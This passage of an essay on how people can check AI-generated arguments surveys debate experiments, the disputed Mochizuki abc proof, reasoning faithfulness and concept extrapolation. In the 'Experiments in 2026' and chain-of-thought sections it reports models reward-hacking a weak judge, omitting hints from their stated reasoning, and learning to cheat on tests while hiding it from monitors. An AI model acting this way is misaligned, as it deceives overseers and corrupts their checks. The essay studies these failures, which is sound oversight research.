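In the example with five rounds and 100,000 steps, about 3,100 runs would catch a false answer with 95% probability if ρ is 4. If ρ is 10, it would take about 300,000 runs, three times the number of steps. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better as long as it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can put questions to people but uses no information about how they reach their answers. They see little prospect of obtaining that information.

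A method with only one AI faces the same obstacle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how a single untrusted AI can prove its result to a weak checker if the result would still hold when human judges gave a small share of wrong answers. The paper cites a proof by other researchers that no such method works for every computation, because when a result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to look at every answer.

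Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. That should help with independent mistakes, but not with mistakes caused by a faulty concept that everyone shares.

### Experiments in 2026

Researchers have begun to train AI systems through debate, with encouraging but limited results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind in which a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge rated highly, so the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. Adding a critic prevented the fall and raised the peak. The improvement closed about 45% of the gap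 between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers.

The critics did not argue well, however. In a post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques full of bold type and capital letters which demanded that the judge reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable" flaw. The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques because, in early trials without a limit, the critic misled the judge and accuracy collapsed. The experiment also used competition mathematics problems, whose solutions are far shorter than the arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano.

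How much debate helps depends on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better than letting one AI argue its case unopposed, but only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), in which debaters argued assigned sides for three rounds and could not concede, suggests that debate may help human judges more than weaker AI judges. If so, experiments with AI judges may understate how much debate can help people.

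Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover-estimator debate by training small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on questions about long passages of text, with larger commercial models in place of the human judge. The models hardly learned anything. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and nearly all the estimator's probabilities were close to 50% even though it was given the passage.

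Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because incentives that work in theory may not be learnable in practice. That may be true, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. They list model size among its limitations, and a prover that cannot break a claim into relevant parts has not really carried out the protocol. They also kept the debates shallow and planted no hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test whether the protocol withstands obfuscated arguments.

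## Reasoning that reviewers cannot follow

Debate works only if the judge can understand the step on which the debaters finally disagree, so a judge who has never learned the concepts in that step cannot settle the disagreement. A judge may also understand every line of an argument and still be misled, because the AI reached its answer some other way and the text leaves that out. Studying the concepts would in principle help with the first problem, but it would not reveal what the text omits.

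### A proof in a new vocabulary

The best-documented dispute over unfamiliar concepts is between human mathematicians. In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory and said they proved the famous abc conjecture. Fourteen years later, mathematicians still disagree about whether the papers prove it.

The conjecture is about sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers that share no prime factor. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 16 = 21, those primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product, 210, is much larger than 21. For 5 + 27 = 32, they are 2, 3 and 5, and their product, 30, is slightly smaller than 32. According to Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018), the product is smaller than c in only seven of the 3,044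 such sums with a and b up to 100. The conjecture says that if the product is raised to any fixed power above 1, even 1.02, only finitely many sums have a c larger than the result.

So anyone can test the conjecture without knowing any theory, and it does well in such tests. The proof is much harder to check. It runs to more than 500 pages, relies on roughly 500 pages of Mochizuki's earlier work, and uses its own terms, such as "Hodge theaters", "prime-strips" and "log-shells". Readers found pages of definitions, then theorems whose proofs were little more than statements that the theorems followed from the definitions.

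The exception was Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Its proof is nine pages long, and the whole argument depends on it. After a conference on the theory in Oxford in 2015, three mathematicians wrote separately to Brian Conrad of Stanford University to say they had followed the papers up to that proof. One of them was Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, who later won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

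### How the argument is supposed to work

Very roughly, Mochizuki assigns each sum a number h that measures its size, and tries to show that h cannot be too large. If someone could prove that 2h ≤ h + C, where C is fairly small, subtracting h from both sides would give h ≤ C, the kind of bound the conjecture needs.

The doubling comes from an unusual matching between two copies of a number system. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) illustrates this with powers. Suppose each number in one copy is matched with its square in the other, so that 2 goes with 4 and 3 goes with 9. This matching preserves multiplication, since 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 9 = 36, the square of 6. It doesn't preserve addition, since 2 + 3 = 5 but 4 + 9 = 13, not 25. Anyone who uses it therefore has to label each number with the copy it belongs to, and may carry across only facts that don't depend on addition. Mochizuki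 measures size by logarithms, and squaring a number doubles its logarithm.

Theorem 3.11 gives a procedure for describing objects in one copy using only information that both copies share. Because the shared information is incomplete, the procedure returns a range of possible results. Corollary 3.12 is, in effect, the claim that the size of the original object lies within this range and so cannot exceed its upper limit. The inequality that leads to the abc conjecture follows from this claim.

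### The objection of 2018

In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix, an expert in Mochizuki's field at Goethe University Frankfurt, went to Kyoto for five days of talks with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They left convinced that there was no proof. In *Why abc is still a conjecture*, they place the fault in the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 and write that small changes will not rescue the strategy.

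Scholze and Stix's objection is about units of measurement. The argument compares sizes in different copies of the real numbers, so it has to convert from each copy to the next. Scholze and Stix drew six of these copies in a loop. Converting in either direction round the loop should give the same result, but it does not with the scaling factors that Mochizuki's inequality needs. Stix told Quanta Magazine that if the measuring stick shrinks by a factor you don't control, "you lose control over what the inequality actually means". Choosing conversions that agree all the way round removes those scaling factors, and the inequality then reduces to the claim that a certain quantity, which can never be negative, is at least about zero.

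To reach this conclusion, Scholze and Stix simplified the theory drastically, treating identical copies of an object as one object. They knew people could object to this. They defend it by saying that Mochizuki accepted some of the simplifications, that he could not convince them the others were forbidden, and that they are certain the problem would remain with every detail restored. They also observe that their simplifications make Theorem 3.11 trivial rather than false.

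### Mochizuki's reply

In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)* (2018), Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had refuted an argument of their own rather than his. He writes that the loop they criticise "never occurs" in his proof and arises only because they merged objects that are distinct in his theory.

Mochizuki (2019), in *Report on Discussions, Held During the Period March 15*, gives a simple example of the mistake, slightly rearranged here. Let A and B be positive numbers, with A defined as 2B. Suppose someone proves that 2A ≤ 2B + 1. Since 2B is A, it follows that 2A ≤ A + 1, and so A ≤ 1. A critic who thinks the labels are pointless then sets A equal to B. This introduces a contradiction, because A = 2A and A must therefore be zero, although it was supposed to be positive.

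The model shows that merging two objects can ruin a sound argument, but not that Mochizuki's argument is sound, because it assumes a proof of 2A ≤ 2B + 1, from which the conclusion follows in one line. Scholze and Stix doubt that Theorem 3.11 supplies a comparable inequality. Mochizuki himself later wrote, in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), that they never contested the theorem itself, only that anything useful about whole numbers follows from it. He also complains there that they have never proved any logical relationship between their simplified version and his theory. That complaint is fair, because their paper asserts the relationship with certainty but doesn't prove it. But the burden of showing that Corollary 3.12 follows is still on the person who claims it does.

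The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal that Mochizuki's institute publishes and that he was editing while they were under review. Fesenko, a supporter, writes in *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes* that specially appointed editors made the decision. Publication changed few minds. A reader's comment on Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* quotes Scholze as writing in 2020 that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work".

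Both sides may also be partly wrong. Joshi's *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) argues that Mochizuki's proof needs many different versions of a certain arithmetic structure, and that he never adequately establishes that even two exist. On this account, Scholze and Stix recognised the problem but wrongly concluded that different versions cannot exist.

### Five meetings about one step

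Project LANA, a group of a little over ten mathematicians based at ZEN University in Japan, set out to settle the matter by translating the disputed passage into Lean, the proof-checking language. Two of its core members, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, had led a large Lean project that began as a challenge from Scholze. Another, Hoshi, took part in the 2018 talks on Mochizuki's side, and his role has been to explain the theory to the others. Nobuo Kawakami, one of the group's funders, had earlier offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential defect in the theory.

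Project LANA (2026) describes the difficulty in its July interim report. At the first intensive meeting, in February 2025, the members could not see in what sense an object that had passed through the matching could be compared with the original, a problem they came to call the "wall". They also could not tell whether the paper or their own understanding was at fault. They refined the question over three more meetings that year, in Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. In February 2026, in San Diego, they agreed that the question was whether a certain diagram commutes.

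A diagram here is a set of objects joined by arrows, where each arrow stands for a way of turning one object into another. It commutes if every route between the same two points gives the same result. In this case both routes are ways of working out the size of one object:

- The direct route uses all the arithmetic of the copy in which the object lives.
- The indirect route strips the object down to the information that both copies share, then rebuilds it by the procedure of Theorem 3.11, which leaves some choices open.

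Mochizuki describes the two calculations as "tautologically equivalent". The group wants a proof that, for at least one permitted set of choices, the indirect calculation gives the same result as the direct one. The indirect calculation is roughly like translating a sentence into a language without tenses and back again. One would expect the original to be among the possible return translations, but someone has to check, because that depends on exactly which choices the translator may make.

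Project LANA believes that proving this one equality would complete the proof of Corollary 3.12, and with it the proof of the abc conjecture, but the group has not proved it. The group says the equality is "not manifestly false" and makes no claim about how hard it would be to repair the gap, if there is one.

Part of the difficulty is the word "linked". Mochizuki supports the equivalence partly by saying that the procedure's output is "linked" to its input, meaning that the two can be matched in a way that preserves their structure. But any two objects of this type can be matched this way, so the statement is empty until somebody defines "linked" more precisely. One can pair any three cups with any three spoons, but this does not show that they are the same three things. A reviewer who had learned to use "linked" correctly in every example might never notice that it adds nothing at the one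 step where the proof depends on it.

The group partly agrees with each side of the 2018 dispute. It agrees with Scholze and Stix that their loop fails to close and that the factor needed to repair it would make the inequality useless for proving the conjecture. It also agrees with Mochizuki that his argument does not go through that loop, because the argument compares two quantities on the same side of the matching. Kiran Kedlaya, another core member, said in 2018 that Scholze and Stix had found a way in which the argument could not possibly work. In ZEN University's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), he attributes the appearance of inconsistency to a miscommunication and calls the status of the theory unresolved.

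### Why there is no verdict

ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) explains that the group is suspending judgment because it cannot yet tell why it failed to reconstruct the proof. The paper may have a gap, or the readers may not understand it well enough. Project LANA also reports that many members think the original paper does not contain a proof that anyone could formalise, but that they did not reach complete agreement even on that. Hoshi, who has spent more than a year explaining the step, said in March that he had not fully fulfilled his role and that many members still felt there was an insurmountable wall.

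Lean has not settled the dispute so far. After San Diego, Topaz outlined the logic up to the disputed point, and Mochizuki's side wrote code intended to fill the gap. Mochizuki says that the skeletal code for this part successfully records its logic, which he considers simple, but that the code needs more detail before he can release it. Project LANA welcomes the exchange but finds that the obstacle remains and that the code still contains many black boxes, which are parts assumed without proof. If the disputed point is inside a black box, the code would not settle the dispute.

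Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field still treats the conjecture as open. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician in Kyoto, is organising an international research year for 2027 and 2028 to bring specialists together, partly to work on approaches that avoid the disputed theory.

Someone who had only test results could do very little to resolve this dispute. The conjecture passes its numerical tests, and neither of the main critics contests Theorem 3.11, so the record would look excellent even while the proof remained in doubt. Scholze and Stix produced a simpler version of the argument, which is the obvious thing to ask for, but the two sides disagree about whether it is still the same argument. To judge that, a reviewer has to know which distinctions matter, and that requires having learned the concepts.

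Counting the experts who accept a proof is also hard, because a reviewer must first decide whose opinion counts, and the people best qualified to understand a theory are often its author's collaborators. In 2018 Ivan Fesenko said that between 12 and 18 mathematicians had studied Mochizuki's proof in depth and believed it. Conrad had remarked in December 2017 that only mathematicians in Mochizuki's circle had vouched for it.

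Project LANA did give reviewers something they could use by replacing the question "is this theory right?" with one equality that somebody can be asked to prove. But this took specialists, five intensive meetings and continual help from an insider, and it dealt with only one step. An AI that coins a concept could supply explanations much faster than Hoshi, and perhaps more patiently. It could also keep explaining why two things are "linked" without ever defining the word.

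### Readable text that leaves out the reasoning

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. It can be clear and correct in every line without being faithful, just as a pupil can copy an answer from a neighbour and then write a proper solution above it.

If every step of a complete proof is correct, the theorem is true however the AI found it. Whether the text shows how the AI reached its conclusion matters when a reviewer cannot check every step and treats the text as evidence of that process. Reviewers who have not learned the concept are usually in this position.

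Suppose an AI announces that 971 is prime "because it is an Euler value", but really found out by dividing. The prediction is correct, so the reviewer wrongly credits the concept. The AI could also use division to spot 1,681, the first Euler value that isn't prime, and leave it out, giving the concept a perfect record. That record would be good evidence that the AI can divide, but almost no evidence about whether a long argument can rely on the concept where division cannot help.

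Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured omissions of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the suggested answer after seeing the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, and both did so less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reviewer cannot assume that a longer explanation is more faithful.

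Those models are from early 2025, and the experiment is hard on them because it tests a case where omission is easy. A model can use a hint like "the professor thinks it is A" without writing anything down, so it has little need to mention the hint.

Training can make omissions more common. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and a reviewer who reads only the reasoning cannot tell which it has done.

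In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for instance by making the tests stop early. When they penalised it for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

### What the text is still good for

Written reasoning can still help reviewers detect cheating. Before adding any penalty, Baker and colleagues used a weaker model to check a stronger one for cheating. The weaker model caught 95% of cases when it had access to the stronger model's reasoning, and 60% when it had access only to the actions. The stronger model's reasoning often included explicit plans to cheat.

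A model's written reasoning seems to be more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes text that merely justifies an answer from text in which the model does the calculation. When the researchers made a task too hard for a model to do without writing, the relevant reasoning appeared in the text. Models could learn to hide it, but only with considerable help, such as detailed instructions from people or repeated training against a monitor.

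This is fairly reassuring for long arguments, because an AI is unlikely to get through two hundred pages of difficult derivation without writing most of it down, so the text probably records much of the work. The worrying omissions are small and occur early. An AI may have picked its conclusion because of a hint in the question, or tried nine versions of the concept and reported only the one that passed. Either takes a single step, which a model can leave out as easily as it left out the professor's opinion.

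A reviewer who has only a concept's test results can't easily notice such an omission. The text cites a concept that has passed its tests, so the text and the test results appear to support each other. But if the concept played no part in producing the answer, its tests are no evidence for the answer. The OpenAI experiment also suggests how reviewers could unintentionally make this worse. If they approve arguments that cite a tested concept and reject those that admit to a guess, and developers train the AI on these decisions, it may learn to cite the concept and keep guessing.

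## Uses outside the tested range

An argument that is readable, accurately describes how the AI reached its conclusion, and contains no logical errors can still be wrong if it applies a concept to cases unlike the ones reviewers tested. Comparing an argument's cases with the tested range is difficult in practice, because the range is hard to define exactly and readers can easily miss the point where an argument leaves it.

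### What counts as inside

The tested range includes every case that the procedure for picking tests could have picked, so it usually includes many cases that nobody tested. Suppose a reviewer picks 300 whole numbers at random from 0 to 999,999, and the concept passes on all of them. If the concept failed for 1% of the numbers in that range, the chance of 300 passes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The reviewer can therefore be fairly sure that the concept fails for less than 1% of the range, even though 999,700 of the numbers were not tested. The calculation does not apply to 1,000,000, because the reviewer's procedure could not have picked it.

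Even inside the tested range, an argument may rely on cases selected differently from the reviewer's. Proofs often depend on the largest, smallest or most lopsided example, and the concept may fail there even if such failures are too rare for random tests to find.

An argument can also leave the range without any word changing its meaning. Here is one about the Euler values:

1. Each whole number n gives a different Euler value, so there are infinitely many Euler values.
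2. Every Euler value is prime.
3. So infinitely many primes have the form n² + n + 41.

"Euler value" has the same definition in every line, so checking for a shift in its meaning will not reveal the error. The problem is how many numbers "every" covers. Line 2 looks like a report of the forty tests, but the conclusion depends on it holding for infinitely many values of n above 39, and it fails at 40. The conclusion may well be true, but this argument does not show it. In mathematics, "in the limit" and "let n be large enough" also extend a claim beyond the tested range, and "in general" often does so elsewhere.

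### Length and temperature beyond their instruments

Percy Bridgman, the physicist who identified concepts with the operations that measure them, was especially worried about this kind of extension. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, he described how the methods for measuring length change as distances increase (Bridgman, 1927). To measure a house plot, one lays a measuring rod end to end. A surveyor measuring a large area uses a tape only for a base line, then measures angles between lines of sight and calculates the rest. The calculation assumes that light travels in straight lines and obeys Euclid's geometry. One can partly check that assumption on Earth by measuring all three angles of a triangle, but an astronomer working out the distance to the Moon can measure only two. For remote stars, astronomers rely on a relation between brightness and spectrum that they found among nearer ones.

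Physicists calculate the spacing between layers of atoms in a crystal by putting X-ray data into an equation from the wave theory of light. They calculated the size of an electron from the equations of electromagnetism, when nobody knew whether those equations held at such a small scale. To find out, they would have needed independent measurements of length at that scale, but the equations were their only source of such lengths.

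Physicists choose each new method of measurement so that it agrees with the old one wherever both work. Bridgman accepted this as a practical reason to keep using one word, but he warned that more accurate measurements might some day show that the methods disagree. He wanted physicists to remember where the "joints" between methods were. Ordinary language hides these joints because we use the word "distance" for both a star and a goalpost. Bridgman later wrote that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Equations have no cutoff either, because they use the same symbol for the position of a star and of an electron.

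It is also hard to know in advance which differences between cases matter. Bridgman imagined measuring a moving streetcar by jumping aboard with a metre stick, and asked whether it matters if one jumps on from behind or from in front. It apparently doesn't. But with Einstein's method, in which observers on the ground mark both ends of the car at the same moment, the length depends on the car's speed. Few people before Einstein would have thought to test the concept of length at high speeds.

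A thermometer can still give a reading outside the range in which it measures temperature. On an expedition to Siberia between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin recorded a temperature of −120°F. Mercury freezes at about −40°F and shrinks when it does. The mercury in his thermometer had frozen, so the reading no longer measured the temperature. The story comes from NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a book by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang.

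The English potter Josiah Wedgwood could not use a mercury thermometer in his kilns, which were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. Clay shrinks as it is heated, so in 1782 he devised a scale based on the assumption that the shrinkage is proportional to the temperature. To convert his scale to Fahrenheit, he compared the expansion of a piece of silver with the mercury thermometer at low temperatures and with the clay at high ones. He calculated that his scale began at 1,077°F and that each of its degrees equaled 130 Fahrenheit degrees. Silver melted at 28 Wedgwood degrees, which converts to 1,077 + 28 × 130, or 4,717°F, but the modern figure is about 1,763°F.

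The chemist John Frederic Daniell could tell without a better thermometer that Wedgwood's figure for the melting point of silver could not be right. He pointed out that anyone who had used a silver crucible knew that silver melts soon after it becomes bright red, without the enormous amount of extra fuel that Wedgwood's figure would require. Chang requires a new method that extends a measurement to agree with the old one where they overlap, and to fit whatever people already know about the new range. Daniell's objection relied on the second requirement.

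Other people estimated high temperatures from cooling times, melted ice, and the expansion of air or platinum. Chang thinks each method was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, but they agreed much better with one another than with his. Most of their figures for silver fell between about 1,700 and 2,200°F. Methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to agree by accident, so this was good evidence against Wedgwood's clay. Reviewers of an AI's new concept may have no second method to compare it with, and nobody has everyday experience with it, as Daniell had with silver.

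### Words whose rules change from place to place

The philosopher Mark Wilson argues that many words support different inferences in different ranges of use, just as they can be measured by different methods. Brandom (2007), in *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages*, explains this view with the word "weight". Suppose an astronaut who weighs 70 kilograms at home is in a space station 400 kilometres up. The astronaut's mass is still 70 kilograms, the Earth's pull is about 89% as strong as on the ground, and a bathroom scale would read zero. On the ground, treating weight as mass, as the Earth's pull or as a scale reading gives the right answer to ordinary questions, so tests there would not show which idea people were using.

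Someone might reason as follows about an astronaut in orbit. The astronaut is weightless. The Earth does not pull on something that has no weight. Something that nothing pulls on moves in a straight line. So the astronaut will drift away from the Earth. Each premise is true in some familiar sense of "weight", but the conclusion is false, because the Earth's pull keeps the astronaut in orbit.

Engineers test hardness by squeezing rubber, scratching ceramics and striking metals, and these tests do not always agree. For materials in between, which of two samples is harder can depend on which test engineers extend to them.

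*Taming conceptual wanderings* (De Benedetto, 2021) restates Wilson's view in exact terms. A patch is a small local theory with its own vocabulary, subject matter, permitted inferences, boundaries, and rules for passing information to neighbouring patches. A façade is made up of several connected patches. In one type of façade, a word refers to the same property in every patch, but an inference that is valid in one patch is invalid in the next. Operational tests could easily miss this, because checking whether the word applies would give the right answer in both patches.

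Wilson doesn't think scientists should abolish patches. People cannot calculate everything that happens inside a rock, so they use simplified descriptions that work locally. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Wilson describes computer models of a rock that link separate descriptions at different scales. The meaning of "pressure" adjusts to each scale, and cross-checks correct errors in any one description. Scientists can safely cross the boundaries between these descriptions because somebody has worked out the rules. An AI might work out such rules for a new concept too, but the reviewers' tests would not show whether it had.

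### What survived of caloric

The history of heat shows how a single theory can give inferences that hold far beyond its tests along with others that do not. Around 1800, many physicists believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, which nobody could create or destroy. They had good evidence for it. When someone mixes hot and cold water, or melts ice with a warm object, the heat that one body loses equals the heat that the other gains. This table shows what became of some of the inferences people drew:

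| Inference | Outcome |
|---|---|
| In mixing, the heat lost equals the heat gained | True when no work is done |
| Sudden compression warms air, so sound travels faster than Newton calculated | True |
| No engine working between two temperatures is more efficient than a reversible one | True, but needed a new proof |
| An engine passes on all the heat it takes in | False |
| Friction can release only the heat already in the materials | False |

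Newton calculated the speed of sound as 979 feet per second, but the best measurements, which timed the gap between the flash and bang of a distant gun, gave about 1,142. To make up most of the difference, he suggested that sound passes instantly through the solid particles of air. By 1802 Pierre-Simon Laplace had a better explanation. A sound wave compresses the air too quickly for the resulting heat to escape, and the warmed air pushes back harder, which makes the wave travel faster. Newton's figure therefore needs to be multiplied by the square root of the ratio of the heat needed to warm air at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume.

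Finn (1964), in *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, reconstructs how Laplace found a value for this ratio in 1816. Delaroche and Bérard had reported that a volume of air at 36% higher pressure gave off 24% more heat. Laplace used his theory of caloric to get a ratio of 0.36/0.24, or 1.5, from these figures, and calculated a speed of 345 metres per second. The measured speed was 337, so this looked like a success for caloric. But the experiment was wrong. The heat should also have increased by 36%, and Laplace's reasoning would then have given a ratio of 1 and no correction.

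Laplace later adopted a different theory of caloric and made it fit the faulty measurement too. In 1823 he used a direct measurement of the ratio of specific heats, 1.3748, and calculated the speed of sound as 337.7 metres per second after allowing for moisture, against a new measured value of 340.9. This calculation did not depend on any particular theory of heat, so physicists kept it when they gave up caloric.

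The French engineer Sadi Carnot relied on caloric more directly. In 1824 he compared a steam engine to a waterwheel, with heat doing work as it falls from the hot boiler to the cold condenser. He wanted to prove that no engine can get more work from the same heat than a reversible one, which can run backwards and use work to lift heat from cold to hot. Suppose a reversible engine does 25 units of work for every 100 units of heat, and a rival does 30. The rival could let 100 units of heat fall and use 25 of its 30 units of work to drive the reversible engine backwards. If engines conserve heat, all 100 units return to the boiler, and 5 units of work have come from nothing. Carnot took that to be impossible, so he concluded that no such rival could exist.

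The proof fails because an engine uses up some of the heat it takes in. Clausius, in *On the Moving Force of Heat*, noted that Carnot had expressly said no heat was lost. An engine that takes in 100 units of heat and does 25 units of work passes on only 75. If the rival's 30 units of work drive this reversible engine backwards, it takes 90 units from the condenser and delivers 120 to the boiler. The rival has taken 100 from the boiler and passed 70 to the condenser. Overall, 20 units have moved from cold to hot and no work has come from nothing, so Carnot's contradiction does not arise. Clausius restored the theorem by assuming instead that heat does not move from cold to hot by itself. He later used Carnot's principle to define entropy, as *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) explains.

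Heat passed its tests as a conserved quantity in mixing experiments, where it is conserved because none of it is turned into work. Steam engines could have revealed that heat is not always conserved, but those of the time turned less than 5% of their heat into work, and measurements were too rough to detect the loss.

Philosophers disagree about how much credit caloric deserves for the successes. Stathis Psillos argued that they did not depend on the belief in a material fluid. Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, replies that beliefs about the fluid were central to them. Chang seems to be right about how Carnot reached the theorem, but Psillos's view fits Laplace's final calculation better. Either way, physicists needed a later, better theory to separate the sound inferences from the unsound ones. A reviewer in 1824 could not have done so from the results of the mixing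 experiments alone.

### A pattern that holds for every number anyone has checked

An example from mathematics avoids the inexactness of physical measurement. Mathematicians usually estimate π(x), the number of primes up to x, with the logarithmic integral, li(x). Near a large number t, roughly one number in log t is prime, where log is the natural logarithm, and li(x) adds up these proportions from 0 to x.

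Carl Friedrich Gauss found that li(x) was always slightly too high for x up to 3,000,000, and he conjectured that it always would be, according to *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014). Later computations gave the same result. *Prime Number Races* lists the overcount at powers of ten, which appears here in rounded form beside another number that helps explain it:

| x | Overcount by li(x) | Half the number of squares of primes up to x |
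|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 750 | 610 |
| 10^10 | 3,100 | 4,800 |
| 10^12 | 38,300 | 39,200 |
| 10^14 | 314,900 | 332,300 |

In 1914 the English mathematician J. E. Littlewood proved that π(x) and li(x) switch order infinitely often, so π(x) is greater than li(x) for some arbitrarily large values of x. His proof did not show where π(x) first exceeds li(x). In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the unproved Riemann hypothesis, that this happens before 10^(10^(10^34)).

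Mathematicians have since lowered that limit to about 1.4 × 10^316. *A new bound for the smallest x with π(x) > li(x)* proves that the order stays reversed for at least 10^154 consecutive whole numbers near there. Platt and Trudgian showed that no reversal occurs below 1.39 × 10^17, and Jan Büthe later raised this bound to 10^19. The first reversal therefore lies between 10^19 and about 1.4 × 10^316, and nobody has computed both functions at a number where the order is reversed.

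The last column of the table shows why the pattern is so persistent. Bernhard Riemann discovered that li(x) comes closer to counting the primes plus half the squares of primes, with smaller contributions from cubes and higher powers. It therefore overcounts the primes by about half the number of those squares. The zeros of Riemann's zeta function add fluctuations to this steady excess. These usually partly cancel one another, but Littlewood showed that they sometimes line up well enough to outweigh the excess. Relative to the excess, the largest fluctuations grow at least in proportion to log log log x, which has no upper limit but is only about 1.3 at 10^19 and 1.9 at 10^316.

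Testing a few numbers beyond the tested range would not help much either. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated, under unproved assumptions, that π(x) exceeds li(x) for only about 0.00000026 of all numbers, measured on a logarithmic scale. If a reviewer tested a thousand enormous numbers chosen at random on that scale, all of them would almost certainly pass. An argument that needs li(x) to be greater than π(x) for every x would still rest on a false premise.

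### A learned concept on new data

Researchers have measured a similar problem in concepts extracted from AI models. They often use a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a named concept is present. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks that activity into thousands of features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable concept. If a feature really represents "harmful intent", it should still work when harmful requests take an unfamiliar form.

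In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. Probes that combined about twenty sparse-autoencoder features did well on new examples of the kind they had been trained on but distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Ordinary probes that used all of the model's activity were nearly perfect on both. The model therefore contained the information needed, but the features that seemed easier to understand captured it less reliably.

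Ordinary probes do not always generalise well, however. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) studied "answerability", whether a model recognises that it can answer a question from the information it has. The researchers trained probes on one dataset and tested them on four others, two of which they designed themselves. They found good sparse-autoencoder features for each kind of data, but these varied widely in how well they transferred to the rest. Ordinary probes did better on the original data, but their results elsewhere were also very uneven. Performance on the first dataset did not reliably show which probe would work on the others.

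Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, objects that most evaluations of sparse autoencoders may have underestimated them by using clean data that differed little from the training data. That may be true of some comparisons, but the DeepMind test used new jailbreaks so that its data would differ. All these tests also examined particular probes on particular models, so better features may well transfer more reliably.

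### When extrapolation is justified

A fair objection is that people have concepts in order to extrapolate. If nobody could use a concept outside its tested range, it would be little more than a list of past results, and engineers could never build anything new. Bridgman himself expected physicists to make statements about regions they had not reached, but he asked them to remember that these were loose extrapolations that only future experiments could justify.

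A known mechanism can provide some of that justification in advance, if it explains why the concept passed its tests and someone can check that it is also at work in the new case. Laplace's explanation of sound meets both conditions well. It applies to any gas whose compressions are too quick for the heat to escape, and its correction to Newton's figure for the speed of sound depends on a ratio that can be measured without timing any sound. For air the ratio is about 1.4, which raises Newton's figure by 18%. For argon it is about 1.67, which raises the figure by 29%. Someone could therefore have good reason to predict the speed of sound in argon before anyone had measured it. The explanation might fail if heat does escape during the compressions. For decades critics argued that some must, and Finn notes that in the 1860s it was still only an assumption that little does.

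Even when a mechanism is real, trusting it in a new range requires some reason to think that nothing else becomes large enough there to overwhelm it. A mathematician in 1900 could have correctly attributed the overcount to the squares of primes, an explanation that applies however large x is. But nobody had shown that the fluctuations would always stay smaller than this excess, and for some values of x they are larger.

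Extrapolation can also be reasonable when nobody knows the mechanism, if people proceed in small steps and use several independent methods. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an electrical thermometer that he had first compared with an air thermometer. He got −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. The modern value is −38.8°C. Physicists had no correct theory of heat at the time, but the three kinds of thermometer depended on different properties of matter.

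Reviewers can sometimes understand why a concept works without learning the concept. For example, school algebra is enough to show why the formula for Euler values fails at n = 40. So it makes sense to ask an AI to explain in familiar terms why its concept works. If the only explanation uses the new concept, reviewers have to learn it before they can judge where the concept applies.

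## Formal proof: checking every step without learning the concept

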